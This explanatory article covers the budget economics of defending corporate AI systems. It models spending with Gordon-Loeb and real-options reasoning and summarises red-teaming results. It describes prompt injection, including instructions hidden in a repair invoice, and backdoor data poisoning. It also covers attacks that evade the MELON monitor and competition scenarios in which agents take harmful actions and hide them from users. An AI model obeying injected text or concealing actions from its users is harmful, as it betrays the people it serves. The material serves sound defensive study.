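# Why chief information security officers struggle to win budget and staff for defending AI systems against attacks that are still largely theoretical

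## The CISO's task and the attacks in question

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for keeping an organisation's data confidential, its systems available and its records free of tampering. The CISO writes the security policy, runs the team that watches for intrusions, leads the response when an intruder gets in, and reports to senior management and the board on the remaining risks. The CISO answers to the chief information officer in many companies and to the chief executive or the head of risk in others, and usually does not decide the security budget.

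AI has given CISOs more to protect. They must still guard networks, cloud services, applications, data, user identities and links to suppliers. BCG, a consultancy that surveyed about 300 cybersecurity leaders, adds to that list AI models, the prompts people type into them, training data, code written by AI, and AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools, data and accounts that the organisation gives them.

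### How a security budget comes about

Budget calendars vary between firms, but the process commonly starts some months before the financial year, when the finance department gives each department head a planning figure close to the department's spending this year. Salaries, licence renewals and existing contracts take up much of it. For anything new, the CISO writes an incremental request, which asks for money on top of the current budget and justifies each item. The chief financial officer weighs this request against those from sales, product development and other departments, makes cuts, and submits a company-wide budget to the board. A CISO who learns of a new threat three months into the year can ask for emergency money, take it from another security project, or wait.

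The budget pays for staff, software and outside services. To defend AI systems, a CISO could use it to hire an engineer who tests models before release, buy a filter that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or contract a firm to attack the company's AI systems and report what it finds.

Larger organisations also keep risk registers, in which each entry names something that could go wrong, how likely it is, what it would cost and who must deal with it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends using the registers of technology risks as input to one risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders give those risks proper oversight and resources. Those leaders would then have to weigh an attack on a customer-service chatbot against a warehouse fire.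 Insurers have long records of warehouse fires, but the likelihood entered for the chatbot attack is a guess.

The annual budget cycle is also awkward. NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity advises organisations to revisit their tolerance for AI risk frequently, because threats and defences keep changing.

### Three things called "AI security"

When a board hears "AI security", it may think of defending AI systems, using AI to do security work, or resisting AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI and the target can be anything. The preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) treats these separately, under the keywords Secure, Defend and Thwart.

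An insurer that stops outsiders from manipulating the model that sets its premiums is defending an AI system. If its security team uses AI to pick out the real intrusions from thousands of daily alerts, it is using AI for security work. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a widespread AI-enabled attack from February 2026. An attacker with little skill mounted it using several commercial AI services, and used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that many services require after a password.

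The remedy in that last case is older than generative AI. If a board read about the case and approved money for "AI security", and the CISO spent it on a chatbot filter, the company would be no safer from a repeat. BCG reports that established vendors are charging more for AI features in their security products, so a company's spending on "AI" and "security" can also rise with none of the increase going to protect its own AI systems.

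Megas and colleagues set separate priorities for defending AI systems, using AI for security work, and resisting AI-enabled attacks. Knowing which business activities depend on which systems gets the highest of three priority levels for defending AI systems, but the lowest for resisting AI-enabled attacks. Legal and regulatory requirements get the highest level for using AI in security work, because such tools handle logs and sensitive data, and the lowest for the other two. In the draft, they acknowledge that these rankings are subjective and based on field observation and expert opinion. A CISO can cite the rankings to show that a request follows recognised guidance, but they don't measure how often attacks occur.

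An attack can be both AI-enabled and aimed at an AI system, as when a fraudster uses an AI-generated face to fool a face-recognition system. Surveys that cover only one of these categories can count the same event differently.

### Five attacks and where they strike

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the field, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control, among other things. The stage is either training, when a developer fits a model to data, or deployment, when the model handles new inputs. A hypothetical insurer that uses AI to price policies, detect fraud and process claims could face all five of the attacks that matter most here.

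In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a model learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose a fraud ring files several hundred small, honest claims that all name the same obscure repair shop. When the insurer retrains its fraud detector on past claims, the detector learns to treat that shop as a sign of honesty, and the ring then names it on a large false claim. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of planted signal a backdoor. The attacker must influence the data twice, first to plant the signal in the training data and later to present it to the trained model. Hector, in *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact*, an article for IBM, judged that poisoning a closed data set would take a malicious insider or a sophisticated break-in, while data from open sources is an easier target.

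Evasion attacks change a model's input without changing the model. A claimant might retouch a photograph of a dented car so that the insurer's damage-assessment model classifies it as a write-off, though a human assessor would still see a dent. The attacker need not know how the model works. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can fool a classifier by observing its answers to queries, typically fewer than 1,000 of them. Real attackers often use simpler methods. The same taxonomy describes a study by Apruzzese and others of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and none of the mathematical optimisation that fills the research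 literature.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it questions through the query interface that customers or software use. A competitor could submit many thousands of invented customers to the insurer's online quotation tool, record the prices, and train a copy of the pricing model on the results. Hector doubted that many attackers would bother, since anyone with the skill could more easily download and adapt an open-source model. That objection is reasonable for general-purpose language models but weaker for a pricing model, whose value lies in years of private claims data that no open-source model contains.

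In membership inference, the attacker uses the same interface to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often respond with more confidence to records they trained on, and the attacker can use that difference to identify them. If the insurer trained a model only on people who had claimed for depression, showing that a named employee's record was in the training data would reveal the employee's illness. The insurer would have a privacy breach even though nobody had accessed its database.

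Prompt injection arrived with language models. A language model receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text in one stream, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. In the direct form, a user types instructions that override the developer's. In the indirect form, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, a repair invoice might contain white text on a white background instructing the insurer's claims assistant to approve payment. The attack enters through text the model reads while it runs, but the damage can extend to every account and tool connected to the model. *AI and Cyber Security* (Brauchler, 2024), an article for the security firm NCC Group, describes a variant in which one user's text makes the AI system act on another user's account, for instance by deleting it. NIST's index of attacks on generative AI lists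 prompt injection under loss of availability, integrity and privacy, and under misuse, which is more categories than any other attack in the index.

The catalogue is still changing. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). According to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and indexes them separately. Public comment runs until 18 December. A CISO who based last year's request on the March 2025 list would have to revise that request.

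### What "theoretical" can mean

Both supporters and opponents of a request often call the threat theoretical. The word covers at least four states of evidence, each of which deserves a different answer: nobody has ever carried out the attack, researchers or hired testers have made it work, real attackers have tried it, or somebody has lost money, data or service because of it.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, grades evidence similarly in ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "technique maturity". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these levels to separate emerging threats from mature ones. The levels only partly match the four grades.

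| Grade of evidence | What has happened | Nearest ATLAS level |
|---|---|---|
| Never demonstrated | Someone has argued that the attack could work | None |
| Demonstrated only in tests | Researchers or testers have made it work | "Feasible" (in research) or "demonstrated" (in an exercise or on a realistic system) |
| Attempted by real attackers | Someone with hostile intent has tried it; no loss is known | "Realized" (used in a real incident) |
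| Known to have caused loss | Someone has traced a cost to the attack | "Realized"; no separate level |

ATLAS does not separate attempts from losses, the distinction a finance chief is most likely to ask about. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Fraudsters seeking unemployment benefits had used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. That figure establishes only attempts. Federal prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the system, as part of a $2.5 million fraud scheme. A CISO could show a board that sum, although it covers the whole scheme and the wigs were only one part.

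Each grade applies to an attack in a particular setting. The fact that benefit fraudsters have evaded a face-recognition check is weak evidence about whether anyone will retouch photographs of dented cars. A higher grade also doesn't give a probability, since one documented loss proves that an attack can cost money but not how often it will. A low grade may reflect poor detection, because a company that keeps no record of what its chatbot reads will not notice an injected instruction.

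### The state of the argument in 2024

Practitioners once considered most of these attacks largely theoretical. In October 2024 Brauchler told CISOs that the exact threats were "not well established, and many are theoretical", meaning that they were known to be possible but had not yet been seen in the wild. He called model extraction "academic right now". When companies were only beginning to adopt generative AI, Hector wrote that "only a small number of real-world attacks on AI have been reported", and that IBM's team of professional hackers, X-Force Red, was testing models to predict which attacks would come first. There was far more research than there were reported incidents. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

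Both statements are now out of date, because attackers have since used several of these techniques in real attacks. The statements needed qualifying even when they were made. The ID.me attempts were four years old when Brauchler wrote, and his own article mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had poisoned through their prompts and that Microsoft quickly shut down.

Their employers sold AI security services, which makes their admission that attacks were rare more credible. It is also a reason to be more sceptical of the advice that followed. Hector presented the lull as a "rare time advantage" in which to build defences before attackers arrived, but a finance chief could take it as a reason to wait a year. Brauchler said that defending AI models takes essentially the security fundamentals CISOs already use, with a few new twists. A sceptic could therefore argue that last year's budget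 should cover the work.

A CISO who wanted to answer with numbers would start from expected loss, the probability of a harmful event in a given period multiplied by its cost. For most attacks on AI systems in 2024, the probability was unknown, the cost had few precedents, and the effect of a control was uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers can sometimes offer, and that many defences are adopted because they seem to work and may fail against the next technique. They make no recommendation on how much risk to tolerate because, they say, this depends too heavily on the organisation and the use. The CISO, the finance chief and the board are left to decide how to fund a defence whose need nobody can yet measure.

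## Economic models of when to pay for defence

Since the early 2000s, before companies had AI assistants to defend, economists have studied how much a firm should spend on security. Their models require the same probabilities that CISOs lack, so no model can settle a budget dispute by itself. A CISO can still use one to see how much a different guess would change the right budget, and to judge when a finance chief who wants to wait has the better case.

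### The Gordon-Loeb model

Most of this work builds on a model by two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the model, a firm that already has some security must decide how much to add to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The threat probability t is the chance that someone attacks during the period, the vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds nothing, and the loss λ is what a successful attack costs.

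A firm has little influence over attackers, so Gordon and Loeb hold t fixed and combine it with the loss, writing L for t × λ. If the firm spends an amount z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which they call the security breach probability. The firm's expected bill is the loss it still expects plus what it spends:

S(z, v) × L + z

The best level of security spending, z, minimises the sum of z and the expected loss from a breach. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore stop spending when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. If even the first dollar would reduce it by less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

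### An example with three guesses

Take the hypothetical insurer whose claims assistant reads repair invoices and can approve payments. Suppose that an attack is certain to come, that a successful one would cost $10 million, and that

S = v / (1 + z/$100,000)

Under this formula, the first $100,000 halves the vulnerability, and a total of $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. The best spend is then $100,000 × (√(vL/$100,000) − 1), or zero where that is negative. The formula belongs to one of two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied. The last column of the table uses a member of the other family, S = v^(1 + z/$100,000).

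| Vulnerability v | Expected loss with no new spending | Best spend, first formula | Best spend, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $0 | $33,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $124,000 | $90,000 |
| 20% | $2,000,000 | $347,000 | $216,000 |

Under the first formula, the insurer should refuse the CISO's request outright at 1% and approve about $347,000 at 20%. Nobody at the insurer can look up which percentage is right. The result also depends on the formula, and Gordon and Loeb chose theirs for mathematical simplicity, without measuring how real controls perform.

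The probability of an attack is just as uncertain. If the insurer has a one-in-ten chance of facing an attack this year, L falls to $1 million. The best amount to spend under the first formula then drops to about $41,000 at a vulnerability of 20%, and to nothing at 5%. Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can try again after each failure. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A CISO who quotes a success rate to the board has to say whether it applies to one attempt or to a year of attempts.

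In this example, underestimating v costs the insurer more than overestimating it. If the insurer spends $347,000 because it believes v is 20%, but v is actually 1%, its expected cost is about $270,000 higher than necessary. If it spends nothing because it believes v is 1%, but v is actually 20%, the mistake costs about $1.2 million. This difference helps the CISO argue for spending, although the finance chief can reply that the more expensive mistake is also less likely.

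They could settle that disagreement by averaging. Under the first formula, the expected loss rises in proportion to v, so a firm that cares only about expected cost can use its average estimate of v. Equal weights on 1%, 5% and 20% give an average of 8.7% and a budget of about $194,000. A finance chief who puts nine-tenths of the weight on 1% and the rest on 20% would approve about $70,000. The security chief may well choose different weights. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of executives in which chief financial officers were less optimistic than information and security chiefs about anyone's ability to anticipate breaches and estimate their cost.

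### The 37% ceiling and its limits

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of functions, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For the first formula in the example, the maximum is 25%. The insurer would reach it at a vulnerability of 4%, where it should spend $100,000 against an expected loss of $400,000. A CISO who asked for $1 million against an expected loss of $2 million would be asking for too much under either formula.

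*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) gives one condition under which the rule holds beyond the two original families. Each extra dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before it. If r is the share of the original vulnerability left at the best spend, z, then z is at most vL × r × ln(1/r). Since r × ln(1/r) never exceeds 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

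Defences for AI systems may not meet that condition. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has security staff and tools, so even a small addition does some good. The insurer may have to hire its first engineer who can test models, or build an isolated environment for its agents, before any control works. This fixed cost comes on top of the 37%, and if it is large enough, the best decision is to spend nothing. Requesting half of such a project can therefore be worse than requesting all or none of it.

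The ceiling also depends on the assumption that attackers do not respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. In that model, a defender who cares only about expected cost may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb spending level is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. A finance chief who quotes 37% as a general limit is relying on assumptions that may not hold for the AI project.

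In Gordon and Loeb's second family, the best spend first rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information becomes too expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with L at $400,000, spending pays only when v is between about 10% and 70%. A language model that cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from an attacker's may have a v above that range. The insurer might then do better to stop the assistant approving payments over a few hundred dollars. That would leave v unchanged and lower the loss λ, which the original model holds fixed. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to measures that affect both probability and loss.

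In *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, his testimony to a US congressional committee, Gordon (2007) called the model a framework and put the likelihood of finding the truly optimal budget "close to zero". He still thought firms would do better on average by using such reasoning, and he rejected the difficulty of estimating risks as an excuse for not estimating them.

### A version for AI deployment

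*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a firm that deploys AI and can buy defences specific to it. The best defence budget depends on how much AI the firm deploys and on the AI's capability multiplied by the loss from a breach. If that product is 1 or less, in the model's units, the firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defence. Above 1, it should spend the square root of the product, minus 1, for every unit of AI it deploys. The firm should therefore buy half a unit of defence per unit of AI when the product is 2.25, and one unit when it is 4.

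This model has the same square root as the insurer's example and the same range in which the best spend is zero, but it also links spending to deployment. If capability and breach losses stay the same, a company that doubles its use of AI should double its spending on defending it. A CISO using this model would request a budget in fixed proportion to the AI programme's planned deployment, rather than starting from last year's security budget. However, that proportion depends on a breach loss that few companies can estimate, and a finance chief who believes the product is below 1 can reasonably refuse.

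Work of this kind is still new. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which cites Gordon and Loeb's article, uses a game in which one side commits first and the other responds.

### Waiting as an option

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the firm decides once and cannot postpone the decision. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) is one of several later attempts to add time to the model. Real companies often postpone security projects, and economists can value the delay using real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment, and keeping the option to invest later can be worth more than investing today.

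Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in 2003, using an example that Gordon and colleagues retell. A company has a security budget of $2.5 million, of which $1 million needs the finance chief's approval. The security chief wants to spend that million on a consulting firm, which charges the same fee for a full year or any part of one and gives no refunds. The firm's work will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. Both amounts are equally likely, and everyone will know which is right after one month.

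If the company hires the consultants now, it can expect to save $1.44 million over the year, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it can hire them only if the savings turn out to be high. It then has an even chance of gaining $1.2 million (eleven months at $200,000, less the fee) or spending nothing, for an expected gain of $600,000. The finance chief is therefore right to turn down the project now, even though its expected return is positive.

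The CISO still wants to sign at once, because they answer for any breach in the first month. The CISO and the budget holder can therefore disagree even when both understand the arithmetic. The CISO can reduce the disagreement by changing the terms of the purchase, since the option to wait is worth less when the company can recover its money. A monthly contract for a chatbot filter is easier to justify than a three-year licence at the same monthly price.

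Better information has a similar effect. Gordon and colleagues supposed that the company joined a group of firms that share details of their breaches, and could then predict with 85% accuracy whether the savings would be high or low. Its expected gain rose to $646,000, because it could act at once when it predicted high savings and wait when it predicted low ones. With any accuracy above 72%, the expected gain would have been larger than from simply waiting. A CISO who can't get money for a control may therefore have a better chance of getting a much smaller sum to join a sharing group or run a short test of the company's own systems.

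A simpler version of the problem fits most requests to defend AI systems. Suppose a control costs C, the threat is real with probability p, and going without the control for a year costs X if the threat is real. Suppose also that the control stops the whole loss and that a year is long enough to settle whether the threat is real. A company that buys now pays C for certain. One that waits pays X and then C if the threat is real, and nothing if it is not, so its expected cost is p(X + C). Buying now is cheaper only when

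pX > (1 − p)C

A company should buy a defence now if pX > (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that the threat is real, X is the extra loss from waiting if it is, and C is the price of the defence. The left side is the expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from buying now. If C is $400,000, X must exceed $3.6 million when p is 0.1, about $933,000 when p is 0.3, and $400,000 when p is 0.5. A CISO who believes X is $2 million only has to persuade the board that p is above 17%, which is easier than proving that the threat is real.

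### Many threats and a few defences

CISOs usually face many possible attacks and have the money to stop only a few. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender in this position, who owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each with its own countermeasure. The defender knows what the countermeasures cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the exact figures.

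In each round, the defender decides what to protect. The attacker then finds the cheapest attack the defender has not blocked and carries it out if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack worked and can block it before the next round. In Böhme and Moore's calculations, the cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, each subsequent attack costs $1,000 more than the last, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender with perfect knowledge buys eleven countermeasures and suffers no attacks, because the twelfth attack would cost $26,000 to mount.

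The table shows what happens as the defender's uncertainty grows, first for a defender who can buy protection only once and then for one who can add to it after each round.

| Uncertainty (authors' scale) | Buys once: defences bought | Buys once: rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences bought at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
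| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who can add protection later starts with nine defences instead of twelve when uncertainty is moderate. This defender suffers more attacks, but the plan is still better because the money goes where attackers have shown it is needed. The return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible budgeting and do not prove negligence.

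The lower rows are more useful to a CISO whose board says nobody can know where attackers will strike. A defender who is very uncertain and has only one chance to buy protects nothing. If the same defender can add defences later, it buys seven defences at the start, or three when uncertainty is highest. So the model supports a small first purchase with money held back for later, rather than a plan that starts with nothing. A company with an annual budget and no reserve is closer to the defender who can buy only once.

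Something similar happened when British banks began to require PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but they had not foreseen how quickly criminals would turn to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Many banks then began to issue PIN readers for online transactions. Similarly, if an insurer screens what customers type into its chatbot, attackers could hide their next attack in an uploaded invoice.

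Early action does better when the defender has a good idea of which attacks are cheap, or when countermeasures require a large upfront investment. Böhme and Moore found that such an investment raised the best level of early protection when uncertainty was moderate. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends their model to security work done during software development, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. The insurer would get some of both benefits by attacking its own claims assistant before release and fixing the weaknesses it found.

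### When waiting stops paying

The case for waiting depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. The next table varies one assumption at a time in the example of the $400,000 control with p = 0.3.

| Change to the example | Buy now if a year's loss X exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $933,000 |
| The control stops only half the loss | $1,867,000 |
| The control will cost half as much next year | $1,133,000 |
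| Real attacks have an even chance of going unnoticed for a second year | $622,000 |
| The control will cost twice as much next year | $533,000 |

A company learns from waiting only if it notices attacks, which is far from certain with AI systems. In the table's fourth case, the company has an even chance of mistaking a real threat for a false alarm and losing X for another year. A related difficulty, raised in Gordon's testimony, is that firms with better security observe fewer losses. A year with no observed losses can therefore mean that a control worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody saw the attack.

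A company that waits also assumes that a defence will be available when it wants one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences against prompt injection. Eight require developers to restructure their prompts, and four require a different underlying model. These changes are easy to make while the insurer is still designing its claims assistant. After a year of operation, with other systems built around it, the same changes could take months. If retrofitting would raise the price of the $400,000 control above about $1.33 million, the company in the example should buy now even if the intervening year would cost it nothing.

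Progress in research is a reason to wait, because next year's defence may be better and cheaper. *CapLite* (2026) compares defences for agents that run on small language models, measuring how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, each one uses. An agent without any defence used about 28,000 tokens per task. CaMeL, an existing defence, used 93,700 and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, while the new method used 17,100 and let none through. A company that had built its agents around CaMeL would have paid more than five times as much to run them as it would with the new method. The comparison covers only small models and the attacks in the test, but it shows why a finance chief might hesitate to lock the company into today's product.

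The purchase price can also be a small part of what a defence costs. Of the 41 defences in the prompt-injection review, 33 need extra computing and 34 cannot handle tasks in which the agent must act on instructions it finds along the way, as when a user asks it to follow the steps in an email. In the *CapLite* tests, a defence called DRIFT stopped every attack on four of the models, but their agents completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack. The insurer would have to count unprocessed claims as part of C. Published research offers limited help with the estimate, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 18 of the papers it examined (19.6%) reported costs comprehensively, and it warns that their figures are not comparable.

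The models also assume that the company can absorb the loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm that might not survive would pay extra to avoid the risk, and in Böhme and Moore's calculations a single attack destroys only 2.5% of the asset's value. Losses caused by an assistant that drafts replies to customers would probably fit those limits, but losses caused by an agent that can move the company's money might not. The CISO would then have good reason to consider the $933,000 threshold too high. Clustered attacks are another problem, since the first may be followed by several more before the company has installed a defence.

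### Costs that fall on other people

The calculations so far count only the company's own losses. An attack on an AI system can also harm customers, business partners and people whose records were in the training data. If someone uses the insurer's model to discover that a named employee has claimed for depression, the employee bears much of the harm. Economists call such harms externalities. Gordon told Congress that a firm pays the full price of its security while other firms share the benefit, which reduces its incentive to invest. Gordon and colleagues interviewed executives about how they made these decisions and found that the executives gave externalities little or no consideration.

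Leaving out losses to others can change both how much it is best to spend and when. Suppose the attack on the claims assistant would cost policyholders $10 million on top of the insurer's own $10 million. At a vulnerability of 20%, the best amount to spend is about $532,000 if both losses count, compared with $347,000 if only the insurer's does. Now suppose a year without the $400,000 control would cost the insurer $600,000 and its customers another $600,000. The insurer saves money by waiting, although the combined loss of $1.2 million is well above the $933,000 threshold. Böhme and Moore accept that their model leaves out such public costs, and say that a policy response may be necessary even where a defender's delay is rational.

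A CISO who asks for money on the customers' behalf is therefore asking the company to spend more than its own interest justifies, unless some of the harm falls on the company through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Farrow and Szanton examined legal cases to estimate how large these outside costs are and how much of them the courts make the firm bear. Any share the firm bears belongs in L, and a CISO can present it to a finance chief as an ordinary business loss.

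## Laboratory attacks on AI systems

The Gordon-Loeb model requires a value for v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection. Researchers who attack AI systems in the laboratory come closest to measuring it. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its aim. A CISO who cites such a rate in a budget meeting has to know what it is a share of, because the same experiment can yield 3% or 100% depending on what is counted.

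### How the set-up changes the rate

The hypothetical insurer might hire testers to find out whether a forged repair invoice can make its claims assistant approve a payment. They would have to choose what to attack, what the attacker knows and can see, what counts as success, and how many tries to allow.

Laboratory attacks can target a language model on its own or a whole product, including the model's tools and the filters around it. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the results of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated software through a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

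Attackers also differ in their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. At the other two levels, both black-box, an attacker can only send inputs and sees either the model's numerical scores for possible answers or just the answer. Knowledge of the defences also matters. Nasr and colleagues attacked an agent protected by MELON, which runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking software had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had information about how MELON worked.

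*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines studies of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get answers that a chatbot's developer has forbidden. One research team had counted a chatbot's tips on using adult dating apps as a successful attack, although no reasonable reading of the developers' rules forbids such tips. Software often decides whether an attack has worked, and its mistakes can distort comparisons between systems. In one example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the software judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the software overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

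The number of attempts can matter more than how clever the attack is. The same research team had sent 160 forbidden requests to a version of the chatbot Llama 2, once each, and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the requests unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness of the chatbot's answers turned up, and 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in the original study had success rates below 60% on that chatbot.

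### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute held the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants had to make it disclose the record of a patient other than the current user. Contestants could talk to agents directly or hide instructions in material the agents read. Software judged the results, and government experts heard appeals.

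The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers' main measure divided successes by user sessions instead and came to 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones). The organisers also found that contestants had produced every targeted kind of misbehaviour in every model at least once, a rate of 100%. All three figures are correct, but a board that hears only "100%" could easily think every attack works, when about 29 attempts in 30 failed.

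In a successor competition that allowed only indirect attacks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Each contestant could write in one place, such as an email or web page, that an agent would read while working for somebody else. They had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

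The concealment rule greatly lowered the attacks' success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test, so its success rate was 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%, and contestants never succeeded against it in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The two competitions had similar overall rates, but their models, goals and rules were all different, so the similarity doesn't show that agents had failed to improve.

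### From one attempt to a campaign

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the first competition's success rate of 3.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one successful attack is 30% in ten attempts and 97% in a hundred. A CISO could present the same evidence as 3.4% or as 97%. The finance chief would be right to question the larger figure, because it assumes that the attempts are independent.

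Some testers have directly measured the rate over repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates for newer models. The table compares these and the Opus 4.6 figures with the formula's predictions.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Observed |
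|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (graphical interface, no safeguards) | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row. One likely reason is that an average rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose an attacker succeeds 6.8% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 3.4%, but a hundred attempts at each scenario will break only half of them.

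Learning has the opposite effect. In the successor competition, one contestant found a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. After a discovery like that, the next attempt is much more likely to succeed, whether the discoverer makes it or someone who copies the method. A CISO should therefore look for a success rate measured over as many attempts as a plausible attacker would make, rather than calculate one from a single-attempt average.

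The rates Schneier quotes also suggest that choosing a more resistant model is a cheap control. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against GPT 5.6 Sol in 20.0% and against GPT 5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, in 43.9%. An insurer still choosing a model for its claims assistant could reduce its exposure more through that choice than by buying a filter later, and the choice might cost the security budget nothing.

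### Poisoned training data

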